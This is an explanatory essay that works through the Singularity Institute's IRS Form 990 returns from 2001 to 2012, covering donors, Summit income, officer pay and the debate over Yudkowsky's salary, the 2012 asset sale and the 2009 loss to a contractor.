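# The Singularity Institute's IRS Form 990 filings, 2001 to 2012

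## What the returns are and how to read them

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American charity and one of the first organisations devoted to the risks of advanced AI. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. They first meant to build advanced AI themselves. In *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, Yudkowsky (2001) announced on 8 April that the institute had become a public charity, so donors could deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In a longer notice that month, Yudkowsky (2001) said its long-term purpose was to design and teach a "seed AI", a program able to understand and rewrite itself, which would become the first AI to surpass human beings. The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005.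 From 2006 to 2012 it ran a yearly conference on future technology, the Singularity Summit, and in early 2013 it took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

As a charity, the institute filed a yearly return with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and anyone may read those returns. They are the main public record of how it raised and spent money in its first dozen years, and prospective donors have used them to decide whether to give.

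### What a Form 990 contains

Most US organisations that claim exemption from federal income tax must file Form 990 or one of its shorter variants. On this information return, the organisation reports its income, spending, assets and liabilities, describes its programmes, and lists the names and pay of its directors and officers.

On the form, "contributions" are gifts and grants. "Program service revenue" is money a charity earns through its charitable activities, which for the institute was mainly income from the Summit. "Net assets" are what the organisation owns minus what it owes at the end of the year. "Officer compensation" is pay to directors, officers and key employees, which a charity reports separately from other salaries.

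A charity also has to state its purpose on the form, and the institute's wording changed over time. According to Timelines, the stated purpose from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2007 the institute added supporting novel research and fostering a research community. In 2010 it rewrote the entry again to cover the theory of safe self-improving AI and, more broadly, humanity's chances of surviving future technology. These changes matter when checking whether the institute spent money on its stated purpose, because a public conference fits the 2010 wording much more easily than the 2006 wording.

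By law, the public can inspect completed returns. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 and Form 990-EZ* (2007) warn charities that some members of the public rely on the return as their "primary or sole source of information" about an organisation, and tell them to make it complete and accurate. For most charities, only parts of the schedule of contributors are public, so a reader can learn how much a charity received in gifts without learning who all the donors were. Charities also attach Schedule A, which contains the public support test they use to show that they do not depend on a few large donors.

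A donor can learn only so much from these returns, because the figures are the charity's own and the IRS does not require an outside accountant to check them before filing. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page lists an accountant's review for each year from 2012 to 2015 and audits only from 2016. It lists neither for 2001 to 2011. In a review, an accountant questions management and looks for implausible figures; an audit also tests the records against evidence.

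The categories are also broad. Brandon Reinhart, a prospective donor who worked through the returns for 2002 to 2009, found that the institute had put the cost of its 2007 Summit at $101,577 but had spread that sum over several parts of the form. In *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), he asked the institute to itemise its programme spending in more detail, though he acknowledged that the rules did not require it. He also cautioned that tax documents provide only limited information. The form does not measure the quality of research, for example. Charities describe their accomplishments in their own words, and they can give an unread paper as much space as an influential one.

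### The short form and the long one

Smaller charities may file Form 990-EZ instead of the full Form 990. After the IRS redesigned the forms for 2008, the short one was four pages and the full one was 11 plus schedules, according to the Journal of Accountancy. A charity filing the short form still reports its revenue, main kinds of expense, balance sheet and officers' pay. It does not have to divide each kind of expense among programmes, management and fundraising, which the full form requires, so a 990-EZ gives readers less information about how much of the money was spent on programmes.

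A charity can use the short form only if its gross receipts and total assets are both below certain limits. Gross receipts are everything the charity takes in during the year, before subtracting costs. The limits changed several times while the institute was filing.

| Tax year | Gross receipts must be under | Total assets must be under | What the institute filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2004 | $100,000 | $250,000 | 990-EZ |
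| 2005–2007 | $100,000 | $250,000 | 990 |
| 2008 | $1,000,000 | $2,500,000 | 990-EZ |
| 2009 | $500,000 | $1,250,000 | 990 |
| 2010–2012 | $200,000 | $500,000 | 990 |

The limits of $100,000 and $250,000 appear in the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-EZ* (1994) and were still in force for 2007. When it redesigned the full form, the IRS raised the limits sharply for 2008 to give charities time to adjust, then lowered them in steps on the timetable in its *Form 990 Series* (2009). In a background paper on the change, the IRS (2008) estimated that the share of organisations eligible for the short form would rise from 41% in 2007 to 76% in 2008.

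That explains why the institute filed a short return for 2008 between long ones for 2007 and 2009. In 2007 three donors gave it about $323,000, by Reinhart's count, which put it far over the old limit and obliged it to file the full form. A year later, an organisation three times the size could file the short one. So the 2008 form doesn't show that the institute had shrunk or was avoiding a requirement. It could still have chosen the full form, which would have given readers more detail about the only year between 2002 and 2009 in which Reinhart found the institute spending more than it took in.

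The type of form filed gives some indication of the institute's income. The institute filed the short form for 2002 to 2004, so it took in less than $100,000 in each of those years. A full return does not show that a charity exceeded the limits, because a smaller charity may also file one. The institute filed the full form for 2009, when its assets were far below $1.25 million, so either its receipts had reached $500,000 or it preferred the longer form.

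From 2010 the institute had to file the full return, because its revenue was $914,898 in 2010 and $946,356 in 2011, and the limit for the four-page return had come down to $200,000. Under the 2008 limits, it could have filed the four-page return for both years too.

### Where the returns are

The easiest place to start is *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, the institute's entry in a free database that the American newsroom ProPublica maintains. It has a page for every year from 2001. For 2001 to 2009 it offers only copies of the documents, and from 2010 it adds extracted figures for revenue and its sources, expenses, assets, liabilities and net assets. These figures cover only part of each return, and ProPublica warns that an amended return may not show up in its data, so a puzzling figure is worth checking against the document itself.

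MIRI's own list, on its financial page, starts a year earlier and includes returns for every year from 2000 to 2022. MIRI also notes there that the organisation used its old name until February 2013.

Reinhart took his figures from two other databases of charities' filings, GuideStar and the Foundation Center. He copied them into a spreadsheet by hand and published his analysis on LessWrong, a discussion site that the institute had helped to found. His figures are the most convenient for 2002 to 2009, the years for which ProPublica has extracted no data. When he first wrote, in 2011, the latest return he could get was for 2009. That lag is normal, so a donor who relies on Form 990 is usually judging an organisation as it was a year or more earlier.

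Reinhart had no data for 2000 or 2001 and left those rows of his spreadsheet empty in case someone could fill them. MIRI lists returns for both years and ProPublica has an entry for 2001, but neither Reinhart nor ProPublica gives any figures from them. The available figures therefore begin in 2002, the year after the institute started taking tax-deductible gifts.

### Checking one year against the next

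A reader with no training in accounts can test a run of returns with one sum:

opening net assets + revenue − expenses = closing net assets

The closing figure for one year should equal the opening figure for the next. If the figures don't add up, either someone has made a mistake or money has come in or gone out other than through ordinary income and spending.

The 2011 figures are consistent with the 2010 closing balance. The institute closed 2010 with net assets of $439,831. In 2011, according to the ProPublica extract, it took in $946,356 and spent $955,744, a deficit of $9,388. Subtracting that deficit from $439,831 gives $430,443, the closing figure the institute filed.

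In 2012, the institute's surplus of $319,847 added to its opening net assets of $430,443 gives $750,290, but the return reports closing net assets of $752,290, which is $2,000 more. The return subtracts expenses from revenue correctly, and its assets of $758,388 less liabilities of $6,098 do equal $752,290, so neither calculation explains the difference.

The gap may have an innocent explanation, because ProPublica's extract leaves out the full form's line for other changes in net assets. Charities use that line for such things as a rise in the value of investments they have not yet sold, or a correction to an earlier year. The institute reported $332,324 from sales of assets in 2012, so it did have assets whose value could change. The same calculation is also off by $5,609 in 2013 and by $227,872 in 2014, when the institute again reported gains or losses on sales. A gap in the extracted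 figures is therefore a reason to read the full return, but $2,000 is too small to affect an assessment of the institute's finances in a year when it took in $1.6 million.

Reinhart ran the same check on the earlier returns. It failed for 2009, when the year-end balance came out low because of $118,803 that the institute reported a contractor had misappropriated. He also found two discrepancies unrelated to that loss.

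One discrepancy is trivial. In the 2004 return the institute entered $32,445.76 where Reinhart's addition gave $32,450.41. He thought it was probably a typing error, but the balance sheet matched the wrong figure, so the source of the error was unclear. The 2005 return opened with the correct figure. Reinhart put the difference at $4.86, but the two amounts he quotes are $4.65 apart. The 21 cents are unimportant in themselves, but they show that his figures are one man's transcription and can also contain errors.

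The other discrepancy is much larger. According to the 2005 return, the institute should have begun 2006 with $165,284, but according to the 2006 return it began with $95,105. The difference is $70,179, or about 42% of the first figure.

In the full Form 990 of those years, a charity listed its expenses in Part II and described its programmes, with their cost, in Part III. In Part III of its 2005 return, the institute estimated the cost of one group of activities at $72,000. Reinhart noticed that this was close to the missing sum and concluded that the institute had not carried all of that spending over into Part II. If so, the 2005 return understated expenses and overstated the closing balance by about the same amount, and the lower opening balance for 2006 was correct. "The money is not missing", he wrote, because the balances carry forward correctly in the later returns.

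This is plausible but still a conjecture. The two amounts differ by $1,821, which is about as close as one could expect from an estimate in round thousands, but Reinhart cites no correction or explanation from the institute. Later balances carry forward properly, so the gap did not grow or recur. Establishing what the $70,179 paid for would require an amended return for 2005 or the institute's own books.

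## Where the money came from

The institute's yearly revenue grew from under $100,000 in 2002 to more than $1.6 million in 2012. An empty cell in this table means neither ProPublica's extracts nor Reinhart's text gives a figure.

| Year | Total revenue | Contributions | Program service revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | | | |
| 2002 | under $100,000 | under $100,000 | none |
| 2003 | under $100,000 | under $100,000 | none |
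| 2004 | under $100,000 | under $100,000 | none |
| 2005 | at least $132,834 | | none |
| 2006 | | | none |
| 2007 | at least $323,000 | at least $323,000 | |
| 2008 | | | |
| 2009 | | | |
| 2010 | $914,898 | $756,002 | $158,891 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 | $282,134 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 |

The 2005 minimum comes from that year's balances. The institute started the year with $32,450 and reported ending it with $165,284, so its revenue exceeded its reported expenses by $132,834, unless some other adjustment changed the balance. The 2007 minimum is the sum of three large gifts.

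### The Atkinses withdraw

Two of the three founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins, were also early donors. In November 2002 Brian Atkins announced that personal financial problems had forced them to stop giving money, though they would stay on the board. Yudkowsky (2002) wrote in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* that his research fellowship had paid $24,000 a year and that the Atkinses had also let him live rent-free on property they owned. Another donor had given enough to continue the fellowship for four months. After that, Yudkowsky would live on his savings and look for a job if they ran low.

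He estimated that a new sponsor would need to give about $32,000 a year to match the old arrangement, which implies the housing was worth roughly $8,000 a year. Contributions reported on Form 990 exclude the free use of property, so the Atkinses probably gave more than the returns show.

Because Yudkowsky was a director as well as a research fellow, the institute had a voluntary policy of paying his fellowship only from gifts that donors had earmarked for it. Under that policy, it could not make up the loss from its general fund. He doubted that large foundations would help, because their interests were narrow, their funding cycles were long and their committees were afraid of looking foolish. He thought wealthy individuals were the most likely source, and within a few years the institute had found some.

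### How a return can reveal donors' names

The public support test, which measures a charity's reliance on large donors, now covers five years. The institute's 2014 return gives a complete example for 2010 to 2014:

1. Add up the gifts for the five years: $5,333,054.
2. Add investment income and other income, but not program service revenue. The result is total support: $6,219,952.
3. Take 2% of total support: $124,399. Each donor's gifts over the five years count as public support only up to this cap.
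4. Add up the amounts by which donors exceeded the cap: $1,860,446.
5. Subtract that excess from the gifts, which leaves $3,472,608, and divide by total support. The answer is 55.83%, and a charity passes with one third.

Someone who gave $200,000 over the five years would add $124,399 to public support and $75,601 to the excess. The cap does not apply to gifts from governments or from most other public charities.

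For the fourth step, a charity needs a list of every donor above the cap and what each one gave, but it does not have to publish the list. Donors' names normally go on Schedule B, the schedule of contributors, and the public copy of the 2014 return replaces them with the word "RESTRICTED". Schedule A has no such protection, so a charity that attaches the list there makes the names public.

The institute seems to have disclosed excess donations for 2006 to 2009 in its 2009 return, according to *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), an early draft of Reinhart's analysis.

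### The large donors

The three large gifts of 2007 were $125,000 from Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist and co-founder of PayPal; $123,000 from Robert Zahra; and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. Reinhart wrote that these gifts, totaling $323,000, largely made up the year's public support. He gives no total for the year, so their exact share is unknown. If "largely" means more than half, the institute received less than $646,000 in gifts that year, and Thiel gave between 19% and 39% of the total.

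Reinhart took most of his figures for large gifts from the returns, but for 2010 he used the institute's donor page. He learned of Thiel's 2006 gift from the institute's staff, which is a little odd because the 2009 list went back to 2006 and should have included a large gift from that year. Timelines does describe a fundraiser from December 2005 to February 2006 in which Thiel matched donations up to $100,000, and the institute raised enough to claim the full match.

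For 2007, Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, a page on a longevity website, credits Thiel with half of a $400,000 matching fund. His half would be $200,000, well above the $125,000 that Reinhart found. Both figures may be right, since a matching pledge is a maximum and a donor can pay it over more than one year. The return is better evidence of what the institute received in 2007.

Thiel's giving from 2008 to 2012 is harder to trace. MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000, but this is a lifetime total that can include matching funds. Timelines shows Thiel's support continuing until 2015, so it is not known how much of the total had arrived by 2012. The Thiel Foundation's own yearly returns are the best place to look for the missing years, because US private foundations must list their grants in them.

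MIRI's donor page is also incomplete, because it lists only people who gave at least $5,000 and wish to be recognised. It lists Cartmell at $146,700 but omits Zahra, whose 2007 gift alone was almost as large as Thiel's.

### Was the institute too dependent on them?

Reinhart admitted he had been wrong to expect many small donors. In *SIAI Fundraising* he warned that the institute would have to cut its services if it lost any major donor. He wanted it to be able to spend more each year than any one person gave.

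The public support test offers a way to check this without donors' names. Donors above the cap gave the $1,860,446 excess plus the first $124,399 that each contributed. Even a single such donor would have given $1,984,845, or 37% of all gifts from 2010 to 2014, and five would have given 47%. The institute passed the test comfortably but still received a large part of its money from a few people.

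The institute came to rely less on Thiel alone. In the winter of 2010–2011, Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans offered to match donations up to $125,000, according to Timelines. Tallinn had helped develop Skype, and Evans was a technology entrepreneur. They were also large donors, and having more such donors did not make the institute's income steady. Contributions fell by $91,791, or 12%, in 2011. Total revenue still rose by 3% because the Summit brought in $123,243 more than the year before.

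The institute had little in reserve. Its net assets at the end of 2011 would have covered about five months of spending at that year's rate. The institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) mentions "recurring cash-flow pinches" over payroll and renting event spaces, and proposes lines of credit and more varied sources of funding. So Reinhart's concern was reasonable, though the 2011 fall in gifts did not lead to the cuts he feared. The institute spent more that year than in 2010, and more again in 2012.

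### Did the Summit pay for itself?

The Summit was the institute's only substantial source of earned income. In 2013, the first year without one, program service revenue was $1,203.

Reinhart wrote that the Summit was free until 2008, when the institute began charging for registration and accepting sponsors. He also wrote that program service revenue began in 2007 and came entirely from the Summit. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the institute collected some money early for the 2008 event or earned some from the 2007 event without charging admission. Either way, the institute spent $101,577 on the 2007 Summit and probably recovered little of it.

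Revenue then grew to $158,891 in 2010, $282,134 in 2011 and $295,086 in 2012. In April 2011 *SIAI Fundraising* described the Summit as "roughly breaking even". In the final version, Reinhart said that the Summit had produced a surplus in 2010. He did not yet have the 2010 return, so that claim must have come from another source. The institute's *Strategic Plan* of August 2011 said only that the Summit was "beginning to yield a profit".

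Testing these claims would require the cost of each Summit, but ProPublica's extracts do not divide expenses by programme. The 2010 revenue exceeded the 2007 cost by $57,314, though the comparison is a poor one because, as Reinhart noted, the cost had risen every year.

The institute's total spending gives some idea of the Summit's later cost. Spending fell by $612,006, from $1,314,099 in 2012 to $702,093 in 2013. If a little under half of that drop came from no longer running the Summit, the 2012 event cost as much as it earned. However, the Summit was not the only activity the institute gave up. According to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, had taken over its work on rationality training.

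The answer also depends on which costs one includes. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) describes Amy Willey as both chief operating officer and organiser of the Summit, so part of her pay was a cost of the conference. A Summit that covered the cost of its venue and speakers could still have lost money once staff time was included. The available figures fit either a small profit or a loss, and they do not support Reinhart's view that the Summit cost the institute's other programmes nothing.

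### The asset sale in 2012

Total revenue grew by 73% in 2012, but $332,324 of that year's revenue was reported as sales of assets. Without those sales, revenue was $1,301,622 and growth was about 38%. Most of this growth came from gifts, which rose by 51%, while Summit revenue rose by only 5%. The 2014 return lists a slightly higher figure for 2012 gifts, $1,057,440, which would raise the growth without asset sales to 43%.

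ProPublica's extract does not identify what the institute sold, but it was probably the Summit. Singularity University (2012) announced on 6 December that it had acquired the conference. 33rd Square's *Singularity University Keeps On Acquiring* (2012) reported that the deal included the rights to the name "Singularity Institute", and the institute took its present name, MIRI, soon afterwards. MIRI called the transaction a sale, so the institute presumably received money.

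The size of the amount also suggests that it came from selling the Summit. The line shows the sale price of assets minus their cost. In 2014, for instance, the institute sold securities for $871,600 that had cost $1,000,929, and the line shows a loss of $129,329. The institute had only $439,304 in total assets at the end of 2011, so a profit of $332,324 from investments would have required a gain of about 76% on everything it owned. A conference that the institute had built up itself would have had little or no recorded cost, so almost the whole price would have counted as profit.

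Later entries suggest that the buyer may have paid in instalments. Until 2014 the institute used cash accounting, which records income only when the money arrives. It then switched to accrual accounting, which also counts money owed. According to the 2014 return, the switch required an adjustment of $663,840. That adjustment and the $332,324 from 2012 add up to $996,164. Schedule A of the same return lists investment income of $1,000,268 for 2012, although ProPublica's extract for that year shows only $481. These figures would fit an asset sold for about $1 million, with a third paid in 2012 and the rest due later. At the end of 2014 other parties still owed the institute $307,971, none of it in pledged gifts.

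The $332,324 probably includes money from the sale of the Summit, but this is an inference from a few matching numbers, and none of these entries identifies the asset or the buyer. The full 2012 return should narrow the possibilities, because the form has separate columns for securities and other assets. The other document to check is the accountant's review for 2012 on MIRI's financial page.

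## What the money paid for

Staff pay made up about a third of the institute's spending in each year from 2010 to 2012. The rest went to the Summit, room and board for visiting researchers, travel, contractors and office costs, but the available figures do not show how much went to each. Donors argued most about Eliezer Yudkowsky's salary.

### Yudkowsky's pay

From 2002 to 2005 the institute paid Yudkowsky research grants instead of a salary. According to Reinhart's *SIAI*, the institute stated on its returns that it had used no public funds for these grants, because Yudkowsky was also an officer. "Public funds" probably meant general donations, not government money, because an early page of the institute's website, quoted in Timelines, listed individual donors as its only source of funds. That reading also fits the institute's policy of paying him only from earmarked gifts. In 2006 the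 institute began reporting the pay of all its key officers as salary.

Reinhart's text gives an exact amount only for 2009, but he also gives two percentage rises, from which one can estimate 2007 and 2008.

| Year | Yudkowsky's pay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $24,000 a year, plus housing | the rate he gave when the Atkinses withdrew |
| 2003–2006 | no amount available | |
| 2007 | about $73,900 | worked back from a 20% rise in 2008 |
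| 2008 | about $88,600 | worked back from a 7.8% rise in 2009 |
| 2009 | $95,550 | the 2009 return |
| Early 2011 | about $80,000 a year | the institute's own rough estimate |
| 2014 | $103,120 | the 2014 return |

In its return for 2009, the institute reported $95,550 for Yudkowsky in Part VII, which lists a charity's officers. It also entered $83,934 beside an account of his writing in Part III, which describes the charity's programmes. The amounts in Part III are already counted in the return's main table of expenses, but Reinhart at first took the $83,934 for an extra payment and put the total at about $180,000. He corrected the error on the day he posted his draft, *SIAI Fundraising*.

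In the comments there, Yudkowsky wrote that he had received only his standard salary in 2009 and that $84,000 "sounds right" for it. He thought $95,550 still too high, and recalled that the payroll firm had counted his pay for January 2010 in the 2009 tax year. His explanation is easy to test:

1. Divide $95,550 by 13 months: $7,350 a month.
2. Multiply by 12: $88,200 a year.
3. Compare that with 2008. A 7.8% rise to $95,550 implies about $88,600 the year before, a difference of less than $500.

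An extra month's pay is a good explanation for the 7.8% rise in Yudkowsky's pay. He believed his salary had been roughly constant from 2008 to 2010, and one extra month on a constant salary would look like a rise of 8.3%. Reinhart left the 7.8% rise out of his final version.

The $84,000 figure fits less well, because thirteen months at that annual rate would come to $91,000, which is $4,550 less than the reported sum. Yudkowsky was answering from memory, with Reinhart's figure of $83,934 in front of him. That figure may have been only the share of his pay that the institute assigned to his writing. If he was paid the same amount in each of the thirteen months, $88,200 is the better estimate of his annual pay.

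The 2010 return should then show eleven months' pay, or $80,850. ProPublica's extract cannot confirm this, because it names no officers before 2014 and gives only their combined pay for 2010, $201,200. In February 2011, institute staff told Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, that Yudkowsky's salary was about $80,000. That is close to the eleven-month total his 2010 pay records would show, but the match could be a coincidence, since Karnofsky described the financial figures in his notes as rough estimates.

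The staff also told him that the president, Michael Vassar, earned $60,000; the chief operating officer, Amy Willey, $50,000; and Anna Salamon, a researcher, $36,000. The salaries of Yudkowsky, Vassar and Willey add up to $190,000, which is $11,200 less than the officers' total for 2010. These figures are rounded and come from a different year, so they can't show whether a month's pay, about $7,000, is missing. Settling the question requires the full 2010 document.

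A commenter on *SIAI* put Vassar's 2009 pay at about $52,000 and thought Vassar was underpaying himself. Reinhart wrote in his draft that both men reported working 60 hours a week, but he later cited the 2009 return as listing 40 hours a week for Vassar.

### Why the officer line misleads

Reinhart thought it notable that the institute had reduced officer pay while expanding its programmes. He measured the decline from 2006, when officer pay jumped. His text does not give the figures behind his graph, and he acknowledged in *SIAI Fundraising* that the graph still needed work to reflect how long each officer had served.

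That is a serious gap, because the institute changed leaders during the period. Timelines records that Tyler Emerson, executive director since 2004, left in early 2009, and that Vassar announced himself as president that February. If Emerson had earned more than Vassar, or if the post was empty for a few weeks, officer pay would have fallen without anyone deciding to put programmes first.

The decline did not last, as ProPublica's figures show:

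| Year | Officer pay | Other salaries | Total spending | Officer pay as share of spending | All pay as share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $201,200 | $0 | $644,669 | 31% | 31% |
| 2011 | $293,547 | $27,083 | $955,744 | 31% | 34% |
| 2012 | $239,592 | $188,729 | $1,314,099 | 18% | 33% |
| 2013 | $221,132 | $80,257 | $702,093 | 31% | 43% |

Officer pay rose by 46% in 2011, then fell by 18% in 2012, when its share of spending dropped from 31% to 18%. The institute's total pay still rose by about a third in 2012 because other salaries grew sevenfold, so the fall in officer pay does not necessarily mean that the institute moved money from management to programmes. Vassar left during 2012 to found a medical advice company, which may explain part of the fall.

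In 2013 the share went back up to 31% even though the institute paid its officers less than the year before. It had stopped running the Summit, so total spending had shrunk.

A charity reports a person's salary as officer pay because of their position, whatever work they do. Yudkowsky was a director, so his salary counted as officer pay even in 2009, when the institute described his work as one of its programmes. Officer pay and programme spending therefore overlap, and Reinhart was wrong to treat a fall in one as money freed for the other.

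Adding the other salaries improves the total but leaves it incomplete. The institute reported no other salaries for 2010, although it had researchers who were not officers. According to Karnofsky's notes, by February 2011 three people on the Visiting Fellows programme, which housed researchers for a few months at a time, each received room and board plus $1,500 a month. The three stipends came to $54,000 a year. The whole programme cost about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year, nearly as much as the institute paid all its officers in 2010. If the institute had similar arrangements that year, it must have recorded the stipends under another heading, such as grants or contracts.

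Readers can test Reinhart's claim against the full form's breakdown of expenses by purpose, which includes officers' pay. The breakdown depends, however, on how the institute chose to divide each person's time.

### The argument over the salary

The dispute began in April 2011 in the comments on *SIAI Fundraising*, though some of the comments were posted later. One past donor called the $180,000 figure "pretty shocking", then withdrew the remark after the figure was corrected. Another calculated that giving the institute a dollar amounted to raising Yudkowsky's salary by 28 cents.

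The calculation appears to use the institute's income for 2009. Willey told Karnofsky by email that gross receipts that year were $631,794, and $180,000 is 28% of that. (Receipts of that size also meant the institute had to file the full return for 2009.) With the correct pay of $95,550, the share is 15%. As another commenter objected, the calculation also assumes that the institute would divide new money the same way as the old. A donation would not have raised a salary the institute had already fixed.

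Some readers still objected to the corrected amount. One critic argued that Yudkowsky was asking other people to give up a substantial part of their income because he thought humanity's survival might depend on the work. If he believed that, the critic said, he could help pay for it by accepting a lower salary. The critic did not expect him to live in poverty, but suggested a smaller home and a cheaper part of the country.

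Yudkowsky had already said that he was not saving for retirement and spent about as much as he earned, mainly on a large air-conditioned home and healthy food for two people in an expensive area. When a small donor pressed him about his household, he replied, "My salary is my own, to do with as I wish".

One reader tried to work out what the pay was worth in the San Francisco Bay Area. He assumed that salary made up 75% of the $95,550, subtracted taxes and arrived at $49,957. He and his wife lived frugally on about $35,000 in a city where rents were half as high, and he thought rent accounted for the whole difference. His estimate of take-home pay was probably too low, because he didn't need to deduct a quarter before taxes. Part VII reports taxable wages, not the full cost of employing someone.

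Other commenters defended the location, arguing that the Bay Area had the donors, critics and potential employees the institute needed. One compared the institute with the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, which began to receive multimillion-dollar gifts a year or two after moving from Florida to San Francisco. He doubted that Peter Thiel would have supported the institute if it had stayed in Atlanta. The dates are at least consistent with that, since Thiel's first matching fundraiser began later in the year of the move. The critic answered that a few large donors supplied most of the money and would probably continue to give wherever the institute was, and that Yudkowsky could take a lower salary and still live comfortably where he was. The case for the Bay Area explains why the institute had to pay more than it would have elsewhere, but not how much more.

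Reinhart compared Yudkowsky with professional software developers and thought he could have earned a fair amount more in private industry. Reinhart had expected Yudkowsky's salary to be about $70,000, which was a programmer's pay less a discount for working at a charity. One commenter doubted the comparison and proposed putting Yudkowsky on half pay and half time, so that he could test his market value in an outside job. Another replied that success as a commercial programmer would show little about the work the institute employed him to do. A third suggested comparing him with philosophers, writers, teachers and fundraisers.

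That last comparison fits the 2009 return better, because the institute described Yudkowsky's work that year as writing. A programmer's salary helps estimate what he gave up by staying, if he could have got such a job, but it is a poor guide to what the institute would have had to pay someone else for the same work.

The returns Reinhart read did not explain how the institute reviewed performance or set pay. In its 2011 plan, the Singularity Institute committed to publishing a policy for setting its key officers' pay, and MIRI now lists a compensation policy among its public documents.

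### From building AI to writing about rationality

The institute described the early grants to Yudkowsky as payment for work "of unique relevance and value to the Singularity", to AI or to Friendly AI, its name for AI with reliably benevolent goals. That description could cover almost anything he wrote. His publications in those years included an introduction to Bayesian reasoning (a method of revising beliefs in light of evidence) and a paper on what goals a powerful AI should have.

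In 2001 the institute also began developing Flare, a programming language meant to help build advanced AI. It cancelled the project in 2003. Staff later told Karnofsky that Yudkowsky had decided it was the wrong problem to solve. Yet the institute kept its original statement of purpose on its returns until 2006.

In 2007 the institute's work changed along with its stated purpose, which was now to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence". Ben Goertzel became director of research that year, and in 2008 the institute gave a grant to help found OpenCog, his project to build a general AI. According to Timelines, by 2010 the institute had lost interest in OpenCog and Goertzel had stepped down. The purpose on the 2010 return began with developing "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, a more modest aim that matched what the institute could do by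 then.

Outreach is harder to trace through the purpose line. In April 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that the institute was starting to "evangelize Friendly AI to other AI projects", but its stated purpose did not mention persuading anyone. The Summit therefore expanded an existing activity, though it cost far more than any of the institute's earlier outreach.

The institute listed three programmes in its 2009 return: the Summit, the Visiting Fellows and Yudkowsky's writing. Salamon (2009) wrote in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* that 15 Less Wrong readers had spent the previous summer working on projects in a big house in Santa Clara. The institute was now inviting people year-round. It also reported in the return that Yudkowsky had finished his long series of Less Wrong posts and was "putting together his blog posts into a book on rationality".

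Day to day, this work was far from building AI, but Yudkowsky had planned it years earlier. Timelines records that in April 2003 he told a mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book about rationality. The institute could reasonably count the writing as recruitment for its original purpose. The $83,934 paid for the posts, but the filings don't show whether they attracted the programmers.

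The purpose line stayed the same from 2010 to 2012, but the work changed considerably. Karnofsky's notes show that in February 2011 Yudkowsky was turning his posts into two books, and Salamon and a colleague were trying to get the institute's ideas into academic journals. The visiting fellows were working on models of friendliness and on why humanity has seen no signs of alien life. Vassar was planning a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects such as diet. Even the broad 2010 wording hardly covers such a panel, though staff said it might operate outside the institute.

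That summer the institute also ran two rationality training camps. In its August plan, it proposed handing such training to another organisation and expected Yudkowsky to finish his books and "return to Friendly AI research". By its own account, then, its best-known researcher was working mainly on something else in 2011. The institute held its first workshop on mathematical problems in AI safety in November 2012, so most of the spending in the 2012 return came before this shift towards research.

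## The 2009 loss and the judgements donors and critics drew

In its 2009 return, the institute reported losing $118,803 to "Misappropriation of assets, by a contractor" and said it had filed suit to recover the money. It gave few other details.

Since 2008, charities filing the full Form 990 have had to report whether, during the year, they learned of a large diversion of their assets. A charity that answers yes must explain what happened, but under the form's instructions it should not name the person responsible.

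### How large the loss was

The 2010 figures from ProPublica are enough to estimate how much the institute had left at the end of 2009:

1. Start with net assets at the end of 2010: $439,831.
2. Subtract that year's surplus of $270,229. The result is $169,602, the net assets at the end of 2009.
3. Add back the loss: $288,405.
4. Divide $118,803 by $288,405: 41%.

The institute therefore lost about two-fifths of what it would otherwise have owned. The estimate assumes that only ordinary income and spending changed the balance in 2010.

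Karnofsky (2012) compared the loss with the institute's budget in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique he published that May. The 2009 budget was $541,080, so the loss was 22% of it, or more than two and a half months of spending.

His figure also helps explain what happened to the institute's savings. If the institute spent its whole budget in 2009, and the budget did not include the loss, its gross receipts of $631,794 left a surplus of about $90,700 before the loss and a deficit of about $28,100 after it. That fits Reinhart's remark in *SIAI Fundraising* that assets would have started growing again in 2009 without the theft.

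An early police report put the loss at only $51,000. A reader quoted it in the comments on Reinhart's draft and guessed that the theft had turned out to be larger than first thought. That is reasonable, but the institute's later statements do not explain the difference.

### How much the institute recovered

When Reinhart wrote in 2011, the institute was still pursuing restitution. A commenter on his draft who knew something of the case said the institute had not yet recovered most of the money.

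Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in November 2011, gave the next update in a reply to Karnofsky in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He wrote that the institute had won stipulated judgments (court orders whose terms both sides have accepted) for much of the money and had court dates coming up for the rest.

By July the institute had court judgments for the full amount. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) wrote that the institute had "already recovered several thousand dollars". Even $10,000 would have been only 8% of the loss. He also attributed the theft to "two former employees", whereas the institute had attributed it to a single contractor in its return.

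The figures extracted from the later returns do not identify any repayments. Gifts and program service revenue made up all but $5 of the institute's revenue in 2010 and all but $11 in 2011. In 2012 the rest came from asset sales and $481 of investment income. If the institute counted recovered money as revenue, it must have reported it under one of those headings.

The institute could also have recorded the money as an adjustment to net assets. A repayment might account for the unexplained $2,000 in the 2012 balance, though that sum is a little low for "several thousand dollars". Nothing in the extracts indicates that the institute had recovered a large part of the loss by the end of 2012.

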